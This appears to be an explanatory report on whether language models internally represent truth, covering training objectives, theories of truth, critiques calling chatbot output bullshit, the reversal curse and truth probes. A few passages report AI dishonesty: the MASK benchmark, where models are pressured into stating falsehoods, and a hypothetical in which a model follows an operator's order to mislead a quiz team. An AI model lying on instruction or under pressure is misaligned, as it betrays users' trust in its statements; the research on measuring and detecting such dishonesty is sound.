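# Truth in language models: whether they represent it, and what that means for laws that require truthful output

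## What a language model computes and what "truth" could mean for it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask these assistants factual questions every day, and lawmakers and regulators in several countries have begun to write rules requiring the answers to be "accurate" or "truthful". Those words have fairly settled meanings when applied to witnesses, advertisers and encyclopaedias. Whether they also apply to a program that predicts text depends partly on what the program computes and partly on what we mean by truth.

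### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026), a formal account for mathematicians, describes a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

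The numbers inside the model that produce these probabilities are its weights, here written θ. Training adjusts them to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1};\theta)$$

The loss at each position in a training text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.61. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the total loss across a very large body of text. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens.

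Nothing in the formula refers to whether the text is true. Machine-learning papers such as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) use the term "ground-truth token", but it means only the token that the dataset contains at that position. If a web page contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" is the ground-truth token, and the model scores better if it assigned "Sydney" a high probability.

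Suppose that in the training text "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 70 per cent of the time, "Sydney" 20 per cent, and a single other word the remaining 10 per cent. A model with only those words to go on gets its lowest average loss, about 0.80, by reproducing exactly these frequencies. A model that put 0.98 on Canberra and 0.01 on each alternative would answer much more like a person who knows some geography, but its average loss would be about 1.40, and training would move it back towards the text's frequencies. The same holds for any set of frequencies, because average loss is the sum of the text's own unpredictability and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text. Training can reduce only the mismatch, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

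*PretrainRL* (2026) names the uneven frequency of facts in training data as a primary source of hallucination, which is fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported. It also says next-token prediction forces a model to absorb a large amount of factual knowledge. For example, people who write about Australia mostly know its capital, so a model has to learn the capital to predict their sentences well, and it learns common errors in the same way.

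### What post-training adds

After this first stage, called pretraining, a model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore train it further, and Wagner and Abend (2025) describe the usual steps in *Express Your Doubts*. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss stays the same, but the text now consists of instructions paired with helpful responses. In reward-based tuning, people judge the model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards outputs with a high predicted score. A penalty limits how far it moves from the pretrained model. More recently, developers have also used reinforcement learning to improve step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools such as search.

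Post-training changes what a model's probabilities represent. Each output is rewarded separately, so a model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. If raters prefer "Canberra", its probability in the invented example rises from 0.7 towards 1, even though there is no new evidence about Australia and the text on the web hasn't changed. This moves outputs towards the truth to the extent that raters know the truth and care about it. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) predicts that feedback from human preferences will improve conversational fit before it makes answers more responsive to the facts. Reynolds leaves the prediction for others to test, but it is plausible because raters can judge tone at a glance and have to look up a date to check it.

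### Activations, weights and the contrast with a database

To turn text into probabilities, a language model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, and at each layer a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers the model computes at a layer for a particular text are its activations at that layer. The final layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations depend on the text it is processing. For example, the words "The capital of Australia is" produce different activations on their own than at the end of a long story.

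In a database, by contrast, somebody enters "Australia" in one column and "Canberra" in the next, and everyone who uses the table reads the row as a statement of fact. People can find the row, trace its source and correct it, and every later query will return the corrected entry. Reynolds refines this with the example of a test for lead exposure. The instrument reading, the calibration log, the database entry and the clinician's report serve different purposes, and perhaps only the clinician asserts that the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. An entry counts as a claim because of the conventions of the people who keep and consult the database.

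A neural network has no such row or convention. Whatever enables it to produce "Canberra" is spread over a very large number of weights, many of which also help produce recipes and sonnets, and the same weights will produce "Sydney" in a different context. No engineer has marked any weight or activation as the place for storing truths, so in this sense a language model does not *explicitly* represent truth. It may still represent truth, because training might have produced, without anyone designing it, a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers look for such a pattern with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from activations.

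### Why probable text is not probable truth

After "The capital of Australia is", the invented model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2. The same words could also come at the end of a short story. The narrator has just moved to Sydney, has told her parents that she lives down the road from the national parliament, and is writing them a postcard to explain why the city deserves to be the capital. When she writes "The capital of Australia is", the model might give Sydney 0.6 and Canberra 0.3. The model is working correctly, since a reader who had followed the story would also expect "Sydney". The same model, with the same weights, ranks the true completion first in one context and the false one first in another, and both times it does what it was trained to do.

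Even in this simple case, the probabilities are hard to interpret in terms of truth. The 0.1 left over after Canberra and Sydney could all go to the word "a", which might begin a true continuation such as "a planned city", so it doesn't measure the probability of other errors. In ordinary text, probability is also split among different wordings of the same fact.

Wagner and Abend separate three quantities that people often treat as one: how likely writers are to use a word, the probability a model should give that word to guess right as often as possible, and the chance of the event the word describes. Their example is a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A model that imitates text will reproduce writers' habits, including a preference for the word "heads" that has little to do with this coin. A model designed to guess right as often as possible should always answer "heads", so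 it should give that word a probability of 1, even though the chance of heads is still 0.6. They also cite findings that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In a 2022 survey they cite, about one in ten American adults believed the Earth was flat. A model that sampled its answers in proportion to public opinion would confidently tell about one in ten users the same.

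The argument shows that we cannot read the probability of a word as the probability of a fact, but the two can still be related. Where most writers report something correctly, the more likely completion will usually be the true one, and Wagner and Abend accept that the two probabilities would coincide if the training text consisted entirely of faithful reports. How far actual text falls short of that varies with the subject. They propose having the model state a probability in its answer ("about 60 per cent"), so that predicting accurately no longer conflicts with reporting uncertainty honestly. They concede that the probabilities models state this way are often poor.

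### Four theories of truth

Only something with a meaning can be true or false. The word "Canberra" on its own is neither. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the output "Paris", which one must first expand into the proposition that Paris is the capital of France. Readers do this without realizing it. They also recognize when nobody is asserting the proposition, which is why the postcard in the story contains a falsehood but its author has not lied. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a proposition true.

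Correspondence theorists hold that a belief or statement is true if it matches a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) sets out a modern version in which the proposition and the fact have the same parts in the same arrangement. For example, the proposition that Canberra is the capital matches a fact made up of the city and its being the capital. A correspondence theorist would compare a model's output with Australia itself, not with what people write about Australia. To support a claim that the model internally represents truth, someone would then have to identify a state that varies with the facts even where common opinion contradicts them. This is hard to test because fact and opinion usually agree.

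The theory leaves open how facts affect the output, and Reynolds concentrates on that question. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" has the same truth conditions whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a text-only model trained on laboratory reports with many such numbers. But only the instrument's figure depends on what is in the sample. If Australia moved its capital next month, a model with fixed weights and no access to news would still answer "Canberra". With a search tool, its answer can reflect the change, so assessments should often cover the model together with its tools.

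According to the coherence theory, a belief is true when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, where coherence means more than the absence of contradiction. A tester can apply this idea to a model without an answer key by asking for Australia's capital, the city where its parliament sits and the city where foreign embassies cluster, then checking that the answers fit together. An old objection is that thorough fictions are coherent too, so a model trained only on a consistent encyclopaedia of an imaginary Australia would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theory is hard to hold without some form of idealism, the doctrine that the world is not independent of thought. Most people who test models for consistency don't have idealism in mind, and they can treat consistency as evidence of truth without supposing that truth consists in it.

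The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce described true beliefs as those that would remain settled at the end of inquiry, and his fellow pragmatist William James held that true beliefs will never conflict with later experience. A pragmatist would ask what happens when people act on a model's output, such as whether a program runs or whether a visitor who flies to Canberra to watch parliament finds one there. A model gets this kind of check when it runs the code it has written and revises it in response to errors, but not when it answers in a single pass. User approval is a much weaker test, because users could approve of many answers that would not hold up under serious inquiry.

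Deflationists think that the other three are looking for something that does not exist. They start from a schema due to the logician Alfred Tarski:

> "S" is true if and only if S.

"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia. Tarski required any adequate theory of truth for a language to imply every sentence of this form. Minimalists, who are one kind of deflationist, go further and say that a theory of truth needs nothing more than these sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deflationism (2021), deflationists think the traditional theories mistakenly assume that truth has a nature to discover. The word "true" is still useful for generalising, as in "everything the witness told us is true".

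A deflationist would check the model's sentence about Canberra as they would any other sentence, by finding out about Canberra. Deflationism is more awkward for research on the inside of models, because it holds that true sentences about capitals, chemistry and arithmetic have no underlying property in common, and so gives no reason to expect a single internal quantity that marks all of them. It does not rule out such a quantity, but the quantity would need some other explanation, perhaps that people write in similar ways about things they accept, whatever the topic.

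Tarski's schema is enough for a rule about outputs. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) uses it because it is compatible with a range of more detailed theories of what truth is. In this report, likewise, a statement is true when things are as it describes them. Neither the schema nor this definition provides a way to settle a statement that informed people dispute.

### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated

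Several neighbouring words get used for truth in discussions of AI, and they pick out different things.

| Term | What it applies to | What one compares |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | a single statement | the statement with how things are |
| Accuracy | a set of outputs | the outputs with a chosen answer key, the "ground truth" |
| Truthfulness | a system's disposition to avoid stating falsehoods | its statements with how things are |
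| Honesty | a system's disposition not to assert what it does not believe | its statements with its beliefs |
| Calibration | a set of answers with confidence levels | the confidence with the share of answers that are correct |

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided that it answers related questions consistently. This working definition does not depend on whether a machine can believe anything in the human sense.

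Suppose a model has learned from text in which Australia's capital is always Sydney. It answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital in half a dozen neutral ways, and it gives directions to Sydney when asked for a route to the capital. When a pupil asks for help with her homework, it again answers "Sydney", which is false but, by this definition of belief, honest. An operator then tells the model to give a rival quiz team wrong answers. When the team asks for the capital of Australia, the model replies "Canberra", which is true but dishonest. An accuracy test would mark only the quiz answer correct.

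Calibration differs from all of these because it is a property of a set of answers rather than a single one. If a model gives a thousand answers at 70 per cent confidence and about 700 are correct, it is well calibrated at that level, even though about 300 of its answers are false.

Evans and colleagues write the main relations in logical notation:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Truthful} &:= \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))\\
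\text{Honest} &:= \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))\\
\text{Undeluded} &:= \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))
\end{aligned}$$

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness, as the homework answer shows. The quiz answer shows that a single true statement can be dishonest, but a system with many false beliefs would need extraordinary luck to state only truths. Evans and colleagues therefore call a fully truthful system almost certain to be honest. A system that never states or believes anything satisfies all three formulas, so they are not enough on their own.

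Ren and colleagues tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. For each of 1,500 propositions, they first gave a model a prompt that created a motive to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. They then asked it neutral questions about the same proposition to establish its belief. They scored honesty by comparing the statement under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the correct answer (a narrower use of "accuracy" than in the table, where it concerns outputs). The models date from early 2025 or before and have long since been replaced, so the scores are only of historical interest. Across 27 of those models, the computing power used in training correlated positively with accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). The prompts were designed to draw out lies, so the rates are weak evidence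 about everyday use. A sceptic could also reply that the neutral question is just another context, no more privileged than the postcard from Sydney, and that what the experiment calls belief is the model's usual completion when it isn't under pressure.

A regulator with a good answer key can check whether a model's output is accurate or truthful without looking inside the model, which is one reason Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard. A rule against dishonest output requires assuming that the system treats some things as true and others as false, and that someone can find out which. A language model represents truth, in the sense used here, if its activations carry a pattern that separates true statements from false ones and the model uses that pattern. The open questions are whether language models do this and whether a law on truthful output needs them to.

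## The case that language models do not represent truth

Several philosophers and computer scientists think it is a mistake to look for truth inside a language model. They argue that the same process produces a model's true and false answers, and that whether an answer is true plays no part in that process. The best-known version of this view applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, which he developed decades before ChatGPT to describe what people say without caring whether it is true.

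### Bullshit as indifference to truth

Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1986) defines bullshit by contrast with lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. Frankfurt therefore puts liars and truth-tellers on opposite sides of the same game, in a passage quoted by Batista (2020) in a blog post also titled *On Bullshit*. A bullshitter takes no part in that game, because the essence of bullshit is "indifference to how things really are", a line that *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation* (Reitsma, 2025) quotes from Frankfurt.

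Bullshit can therefore be true. A candidate who tells every town that its schools are the best in the state will be right in the town that has the best schools. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, a review of the essay, applies a useful test to a president's remark, judging that he would have said the same thing had it been false.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the theory to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They point out that Frankfurt wavers over whether a bullshitter must hide what he is up to. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces, Frankfurt says that a bullshitter always does this, though he need not deceive anyone about the facts. Yet one of Frankfurt's own examples is a sick woman who tells a friend that she feels like a dog that has just been run over, and she is hardly trying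 to mislead him about her knowledge of dogs. The three philosophers therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is up to.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, its design is the best guide to them, and it is designed to continue a text in a likely and convincing way. They accept that true sentences are often likelier than false ones, so the program will do better than chance. A student bluffing through a seminar also does better than chance. They answer the objection that a rock has no regard for truth either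 by saying that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertion.

The case for hard bullshit needs more assumptions, as its proponents admit. Developers arrived at ChatGPT through a process much like artificial selection, and many philosophers hold that selection can give a thing a purpose, as it did with the heart. If ChatGPT's purpose is to pass for an ordinary conversation partner, its purpose is to mislead people about what it is doing.

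Hicks, Humphries and Slater, writing with policymakers in mind, objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it, which implies that better inputs would fix the problem. They expected a chatbot connected to a database to use the entries to make its answers more convincing, with no guarantee that it would report them correctly.

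*ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a commentary in Times Higher Education, objects that Frankfurt's project was a moral one and that the Glasgow paper also misunderstands the technology. The moral objection has some force. Frankfurt was criticising people who could attend to the truth but don't bother, and it is odd to criticise a program for not caring when it can't care about anything. The soft version survives this objection only as a claim that the mechanism producing the output takes no account of truth, and calling the output bullshit doesn't establish that claim.

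In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025), the Berlin computer scientist Rehak argues that AI systems cannot lie, because lying requires knowledge of the truth. Unlike the Glasgow philosophers, he also denies that such systems can carelessly talk nonsense, since carelessness would require an internal state and a motive. Language models recombine strings of characters according to the statistics of their training text, so truth and accuracy are "not relevant criteria" for the responses, and he thinks that, strictly speaking, a model cannot even make a mistake.

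Rehak also says that the outputs are often false. This is consistent with his view, because a reader can compare "The capital of Australia is Sydney" with Australia and find it false, whatever produced it. Rehak denies that the program has thereby failed at its own task. He concludes that people should direct their complaints at the companies that deploy the programs, because the companies, unlike the programs, have interests and may know the truth. That conclusion could hold even if he were wrong about what happens inside the model, and his argument about that is weak. He infers that the model represents nothing because its processes are purely formal, but a chess program is also purely formal and keeps an accurate record of where the pieces are.

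### Completing a text without believing it

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London gives a more careful argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda. Bob says "Burundi". She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob knows that Alice is asking and that she may believe him. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or ask somebody who has been there. BOT can do none of this; the model underneath it has only computed which words are likely to come next.

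Shanahan compares the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with one about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. "Neil Armstrong" is right because of something that happened on the Moon, while "the Shire" is right because of something in a novel. This difference matters a lot to people who use the answers, but the model performs the same operation both times. So knowing that "Burundi" probably follows certain words does not amount to knowing anything about Burundi. Shanahan illustrates the point with "Twinkle, twinkle". Someone can know that "little" comes next, but "twinkle twinkle little" does not state a fact that anyone could know.

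He anticipates the reply that a large enough model, while learning to predict, might develop mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief. He accepts that a model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does. But he argues that its internal mechanisms, "whatever they are", cannot be sensitive to whether its words are true, because it has no access to any external reality to check them against.

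Readers took Shanahan's earlier paper to mean that chatbots are nothing but next-word predictors, a reading he rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). His concern was with how people use the word "belief", which originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. For example, a person who is asked whether a pot is full can go and look. A model on its own is very different from such a creature, and a text-only chatbot is a little closer. Systems that can take in images, fetch web pages or run code are closer again, and Shanahan thinks less caution is needed at each step. Many of today's assistants do some of these things, so his original verdict on BOT, the chatbot in the earlier paper, does not apply to them unchanged.

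Shanahan's paper contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a text-only model doesn't have beliefs in the full sense, which his account of how people use the word makes plausible. The second is that nothing inside such a model can be sensitive to truth. The model's lack of present access to the world is a weak reason to accept this second claim. A prisoner in a windowless cell cannot check where Burundi is, but she can still use what she learned before to sort true statements about African borders from false ones. Shanahan would answer that she once lived among people and maps, and the model never did. But the model learned from text by people who had. Whether that is enough depends on what training produces, and one can't settle it by reflecting on the word "belief".

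### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the reasoning as a formal argument, but something like the following lies behind all of them:

1. Training rewards a language model for assigning high probability to likely text.
2. Likely text is not the same as true text.
3. A state inside a system has the function of tracking truth only if the process that shaped the system rewarded it for tracking truth.
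4. Therefore a language model has no state whose function is to track truth.

The loss function supports the claim about likely text, at least for pretraining, and the postcard from Sydney shows how likelihood and truth can diverge. The conclusion also depends on the premise about functions, which usually goes unstated. "Function" here means what something is for, as the heart's function is to pump blood. Thumping is not the heart's function, even though it accompanies the pumping closely enough for doctors to use it.

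Training a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not refute the argument that language models do not represent truth. A defender of the argument can reply that the probe has found something in the model that correlates with truth, perhaps because true sentences tend to be familiar, but that the model doesn't use as a guide to anything.

### The reversal curse

Sceptics can also point to a strange failure reported in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used facts about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in one set of thirty facts, and always after it in another thirty. They paraphrased each fact thirty times, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the sentences, and then tested whether it could give the description from the name and the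 name from the description.

When the order of the question matched the order in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50.0 per cent of the names and the right name for 96.7 per cent of the descriptions. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.0 and 0.1 per cent, and given a description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random name from the set. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and extra examples of facts in both orders did not help.

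Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It could name the child when given the parent in only 33 per cent of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. They treat this result as tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

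Anyone can read a database row from either end. If a model stored the fact that Barrington directed the film, one would expect it to manage the same. A model that had stored only which words follow which would behave just as GPT-3 did. Logic is not the obstacle, since models reverse a statement easily when it appears in the prompt. (Not every sentence should reverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Canberra is a planned city" does not license "A planned city is Canberra".)

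Reversal failures may arise because the loss function runs in one direction only. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" raises P(description | name) but not P(name | description). *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failures to left-to-right order in a controlled setting and finds that the models had no trouble understanding inverse relations. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) had already reported that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored zero.

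Newer models trained in the ordinary way still show the effect. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) taught new facts to a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. With plain next-token training, the model's accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero. They then hid words in a first copy of each sentence and trained the model to produce the complete sentence after it. Accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities rose to 45.0 per cent, but it fell to zero when they never hid the name, so the model never had to work it out from the description.

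The researchers also compared the models' activations for each fact and its reverse after training. The two were far apart, though they should have been close together if training had produced a single record of the fact. A classifier could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from the change between that fact and an unrelated one. The models seemed to have stored each direction separately. However, the models were small, and the classifier could detect only linear relations, so it may have missed a more complicated link.

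The reversal effect is much weaker in large commercial models tested on well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Among stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions that followed the order of the source and 74 per cent of reversed ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder for any of the thirteen models, and were easier for nine.

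Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions and have trouble only with recall. But the multiple-choice result could also be explained by recall in the direction the model learned. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can go from Oasis to the club where the band played its first gig. Reasoning may help in a similar way. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model that retrieves the description of a possible answer, compares it with the description in the question and stops when the two match. The model still had difficulty with strict reversal from stored knowledge. Many well-known facts also appear on the web in both orders, so GPT-5's 74 per cent doesn't show that it can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order in its training data.

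The curse is therefore good evidence that models store facts in a form tied to the text they came from, but weaker evidence that they do not represent truth. A model that cannot produce Tom Cruise's name from his mother's has failed to find an answer, as people do when they cannot recall a name they know. The model might still register "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as true when given the sentence, and representing truth, in the sense defined earlier, requires only that.

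### What the training objective leaves open

The main reply to the sceptics is that a state can track truth even if training did not reward truth itself. Those who make this reply accept that pretraining rewards likely text and that likely text can be false. They compare training to natural selection, which rewards only reproduction, yet has produced eyes whose function is to detect what is in front of an animal, because animals that can see their surroundings leave more offspring. In the same way, a model might become better at predicting text by keeping track of what the text is about. A model that represents who won a football match, for example, can better predict the headline, the manager's interview and next week's league table.

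Downes, Forber and Grzankowski defend a reply of this kind in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024). A hard-nosed critic could say that a language model only crunches numbers. We call it a next-token predictor instead because training rewarded it for predicting the next token. They think the same reasons justify going a little further and describing the model in terms of the features of language it picks up while learning to do this.

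The test for bullshit gives mixed results here. A model without search does badly on recent changes, since it would still answer "Canberra" if Australia had just moved its capital. But if the capital had always been elsewhere, people would have written different text, and the model would have learned a different answer. Its answers therefore depend on the facts through what people wrote about them. A schoolchild who learned the capital from an atlas is in much the same position, although she can check whether the answer is still correct.

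This shows only that a truth-tracking state could arise. Tracking writers' opinions is just as useful for predicting text, and often more useful. For example, representing what members of a flat-Earth forum believe helps a model predict their posts far more than representing the planet's actual shape. A model could predict very well by representing what each kind of writer would say, without any state that tracks what is true.

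To support their reply, its defenders need cases that distinguish between these possibilities. They would have to find an internal state that still favours "Canberra" while the model is writing the postcard that says "Sydney", and that follows the facts even when most writers share a misconception. They would also have to show that changing this state changes the model's answers, since otherwise it could be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Probes have found patterns that look promising, but how many of these tests they pass is an experimental question.

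Post-training provides another objection to the premise that training rewards likely text. Developers now also reward models for mathematical answers that match a key and for programs that pass their tests. Shanahan thought that fine-tuning changed little. He wrote that a model tuned on human ratings predicts the likely words that raters would approve of. His argument applies to training on approval, and a model rewarded only for pleasing people would fit the Glasgow philosophers' description rather well. It applies much less well to training on programs, because whether a program runs doesn't depend on what anybody thinks of it.

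The charge of hard bullshit rests on the theory that selection can give a chatbot the purpose of seeming human. If so, selecting for correct answers can give it the purpose of getting them right. Shanahan imagines raters building a language model from nothing, by approving random strings until sentences appear, and concedes that the nature of the finished model matters more than the process that produced it. If he is right, we can't infer from the training objective alone that a model has no internal state that tracks truth. We also can't infer that it has one from the fact that it was rewarded for correct answers, because it could earn that reward by learning what answer keys tend to contain. Better evidence would come from testing a model before and after such training, to see whether it also became more reliable on subjects for which it received no rewards.

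## The case that language models carry an internal signal of truth

Since 2022, researchers have trained probes that separate true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. Some have also altered the activations and found that the model's answers changed. Their conclusions range from the modest claim that truth can be read from activations to the much bolder claim that models have beliefs. Nearly all of this work uses models with published weights, because outsiders cannot record the activations of a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

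### How a probe works

A researcher begins with statements whose truth value she knows, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". She feeds each one to the language model and records the activation *h* at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. She leaves the model itself alone. She then fits a formula that turns *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

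$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*w* is a list of numbers as long as *h*. The product *w·h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, *b* shifts the total up or down, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to *p*, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose activations had two entries instead of several thousand, and fitting had produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. If the Canberra sentence gives *h* = (1.5, 0.5), the total is 2 and *p* is 0.88. If the Sydney sentence gives *h* = (0.5, 1.5), the total is −1 and *p* is 0.27. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies the Canberra sentence as true and the Sydney sentence as false.

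Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The standard method, logistic regression, minimises a negative logarithm much as pretraining does, but it predicts a label that a person supplied, not the next token of a web page. The resulting *w* is a truth direction because moving *h* along it raises *p*.

A probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it can reproduce almost any labelling of a few hundred statements. A good score on the statements used to fit it is therefore little evidence that it has found a signal of truth. Researchers also test the probe on a topic left out of the fitting. If a probe fitted on statements about cities, companies and animals can also separate true from false statements about chemical elements, it can't be relying on facts about cities.

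Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simpler recipe that needs no fitting. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

They first centre the activations on zero, so *b* is unnecessary. The recipe has an advantage when activations also carry some other feature, such as the size of the city in the sentence, along a direction that is not at right angles to truth. Logistic regression will tilt *w* to avoid interference from city size, so *w* may separate the examples very well but no longer points along truth. If the true and false statements contain the same mix of large and small cities, subtracting the averages cancels out city size and leaves a direction that points along truth.

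### Finding a direction without labels

Fitting a probe on labels requires someone to know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would still work on questions people cannot answer reliably, so they replaced the labels with the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

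Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two versions, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻). A probe reads the activation for each version and gives a probability that it is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

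The first term, the squared bracket, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. For the pair 0.9 and 0.2, it is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. A probe that always gave 0.5 and 0.5 would be consistent, but its second term would be 0.5², for a loss of 0.25. If a probe gives 0 to both versions, the second term is zero but the first is 1. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

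A probe could still give 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", whatever the question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They assume that truth is then the most prominent difference left, though *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that it may not be.

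The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction is truth, because it gives 0.2 and 0.9 the same score as 0.9 and 0.2. The researchers tried both options in their evaluation and kept whichever matched the correct answers better. Their evaluation therefore relied on labels, although their training did not, and they describe a way to identify the true end without labels in principle.

The tests of Contrast-Consistent Search covered six now-outdated language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and story endings as well as factual questions. "True" therefore often meant the correct answer to a question such as whether a review was positive. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time without using any labels. This was slightly better than the models' own answers, which were right 67.2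 per cent of the time after correcting for any bias towards one of the two options. Logistic regression trained with labels did considerably better, at 83.7 per cent.

### Telling truth from probability

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, an influential early study, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested a probe on topics it had not been trained on. They assembled 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They built most of them from tables and made false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row, so hydrogen might get the atomic number 34. Their probe was a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns than a probe that uses a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn.

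With OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, the probe averaged 71 per cent accuracy on the best of the five layers tested, where guessing would give 50. It did much better on cities and companies (81 per cent each) than on animals (61) or elements (62). Average accuracy ranged from 71 to 83 per cent depending on the language model. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it about the next sentence gave only 54 per cent. Choosing whichever of "It is true that" and "It is false that" made the rest of the sentence more probable gave 56 per cent.

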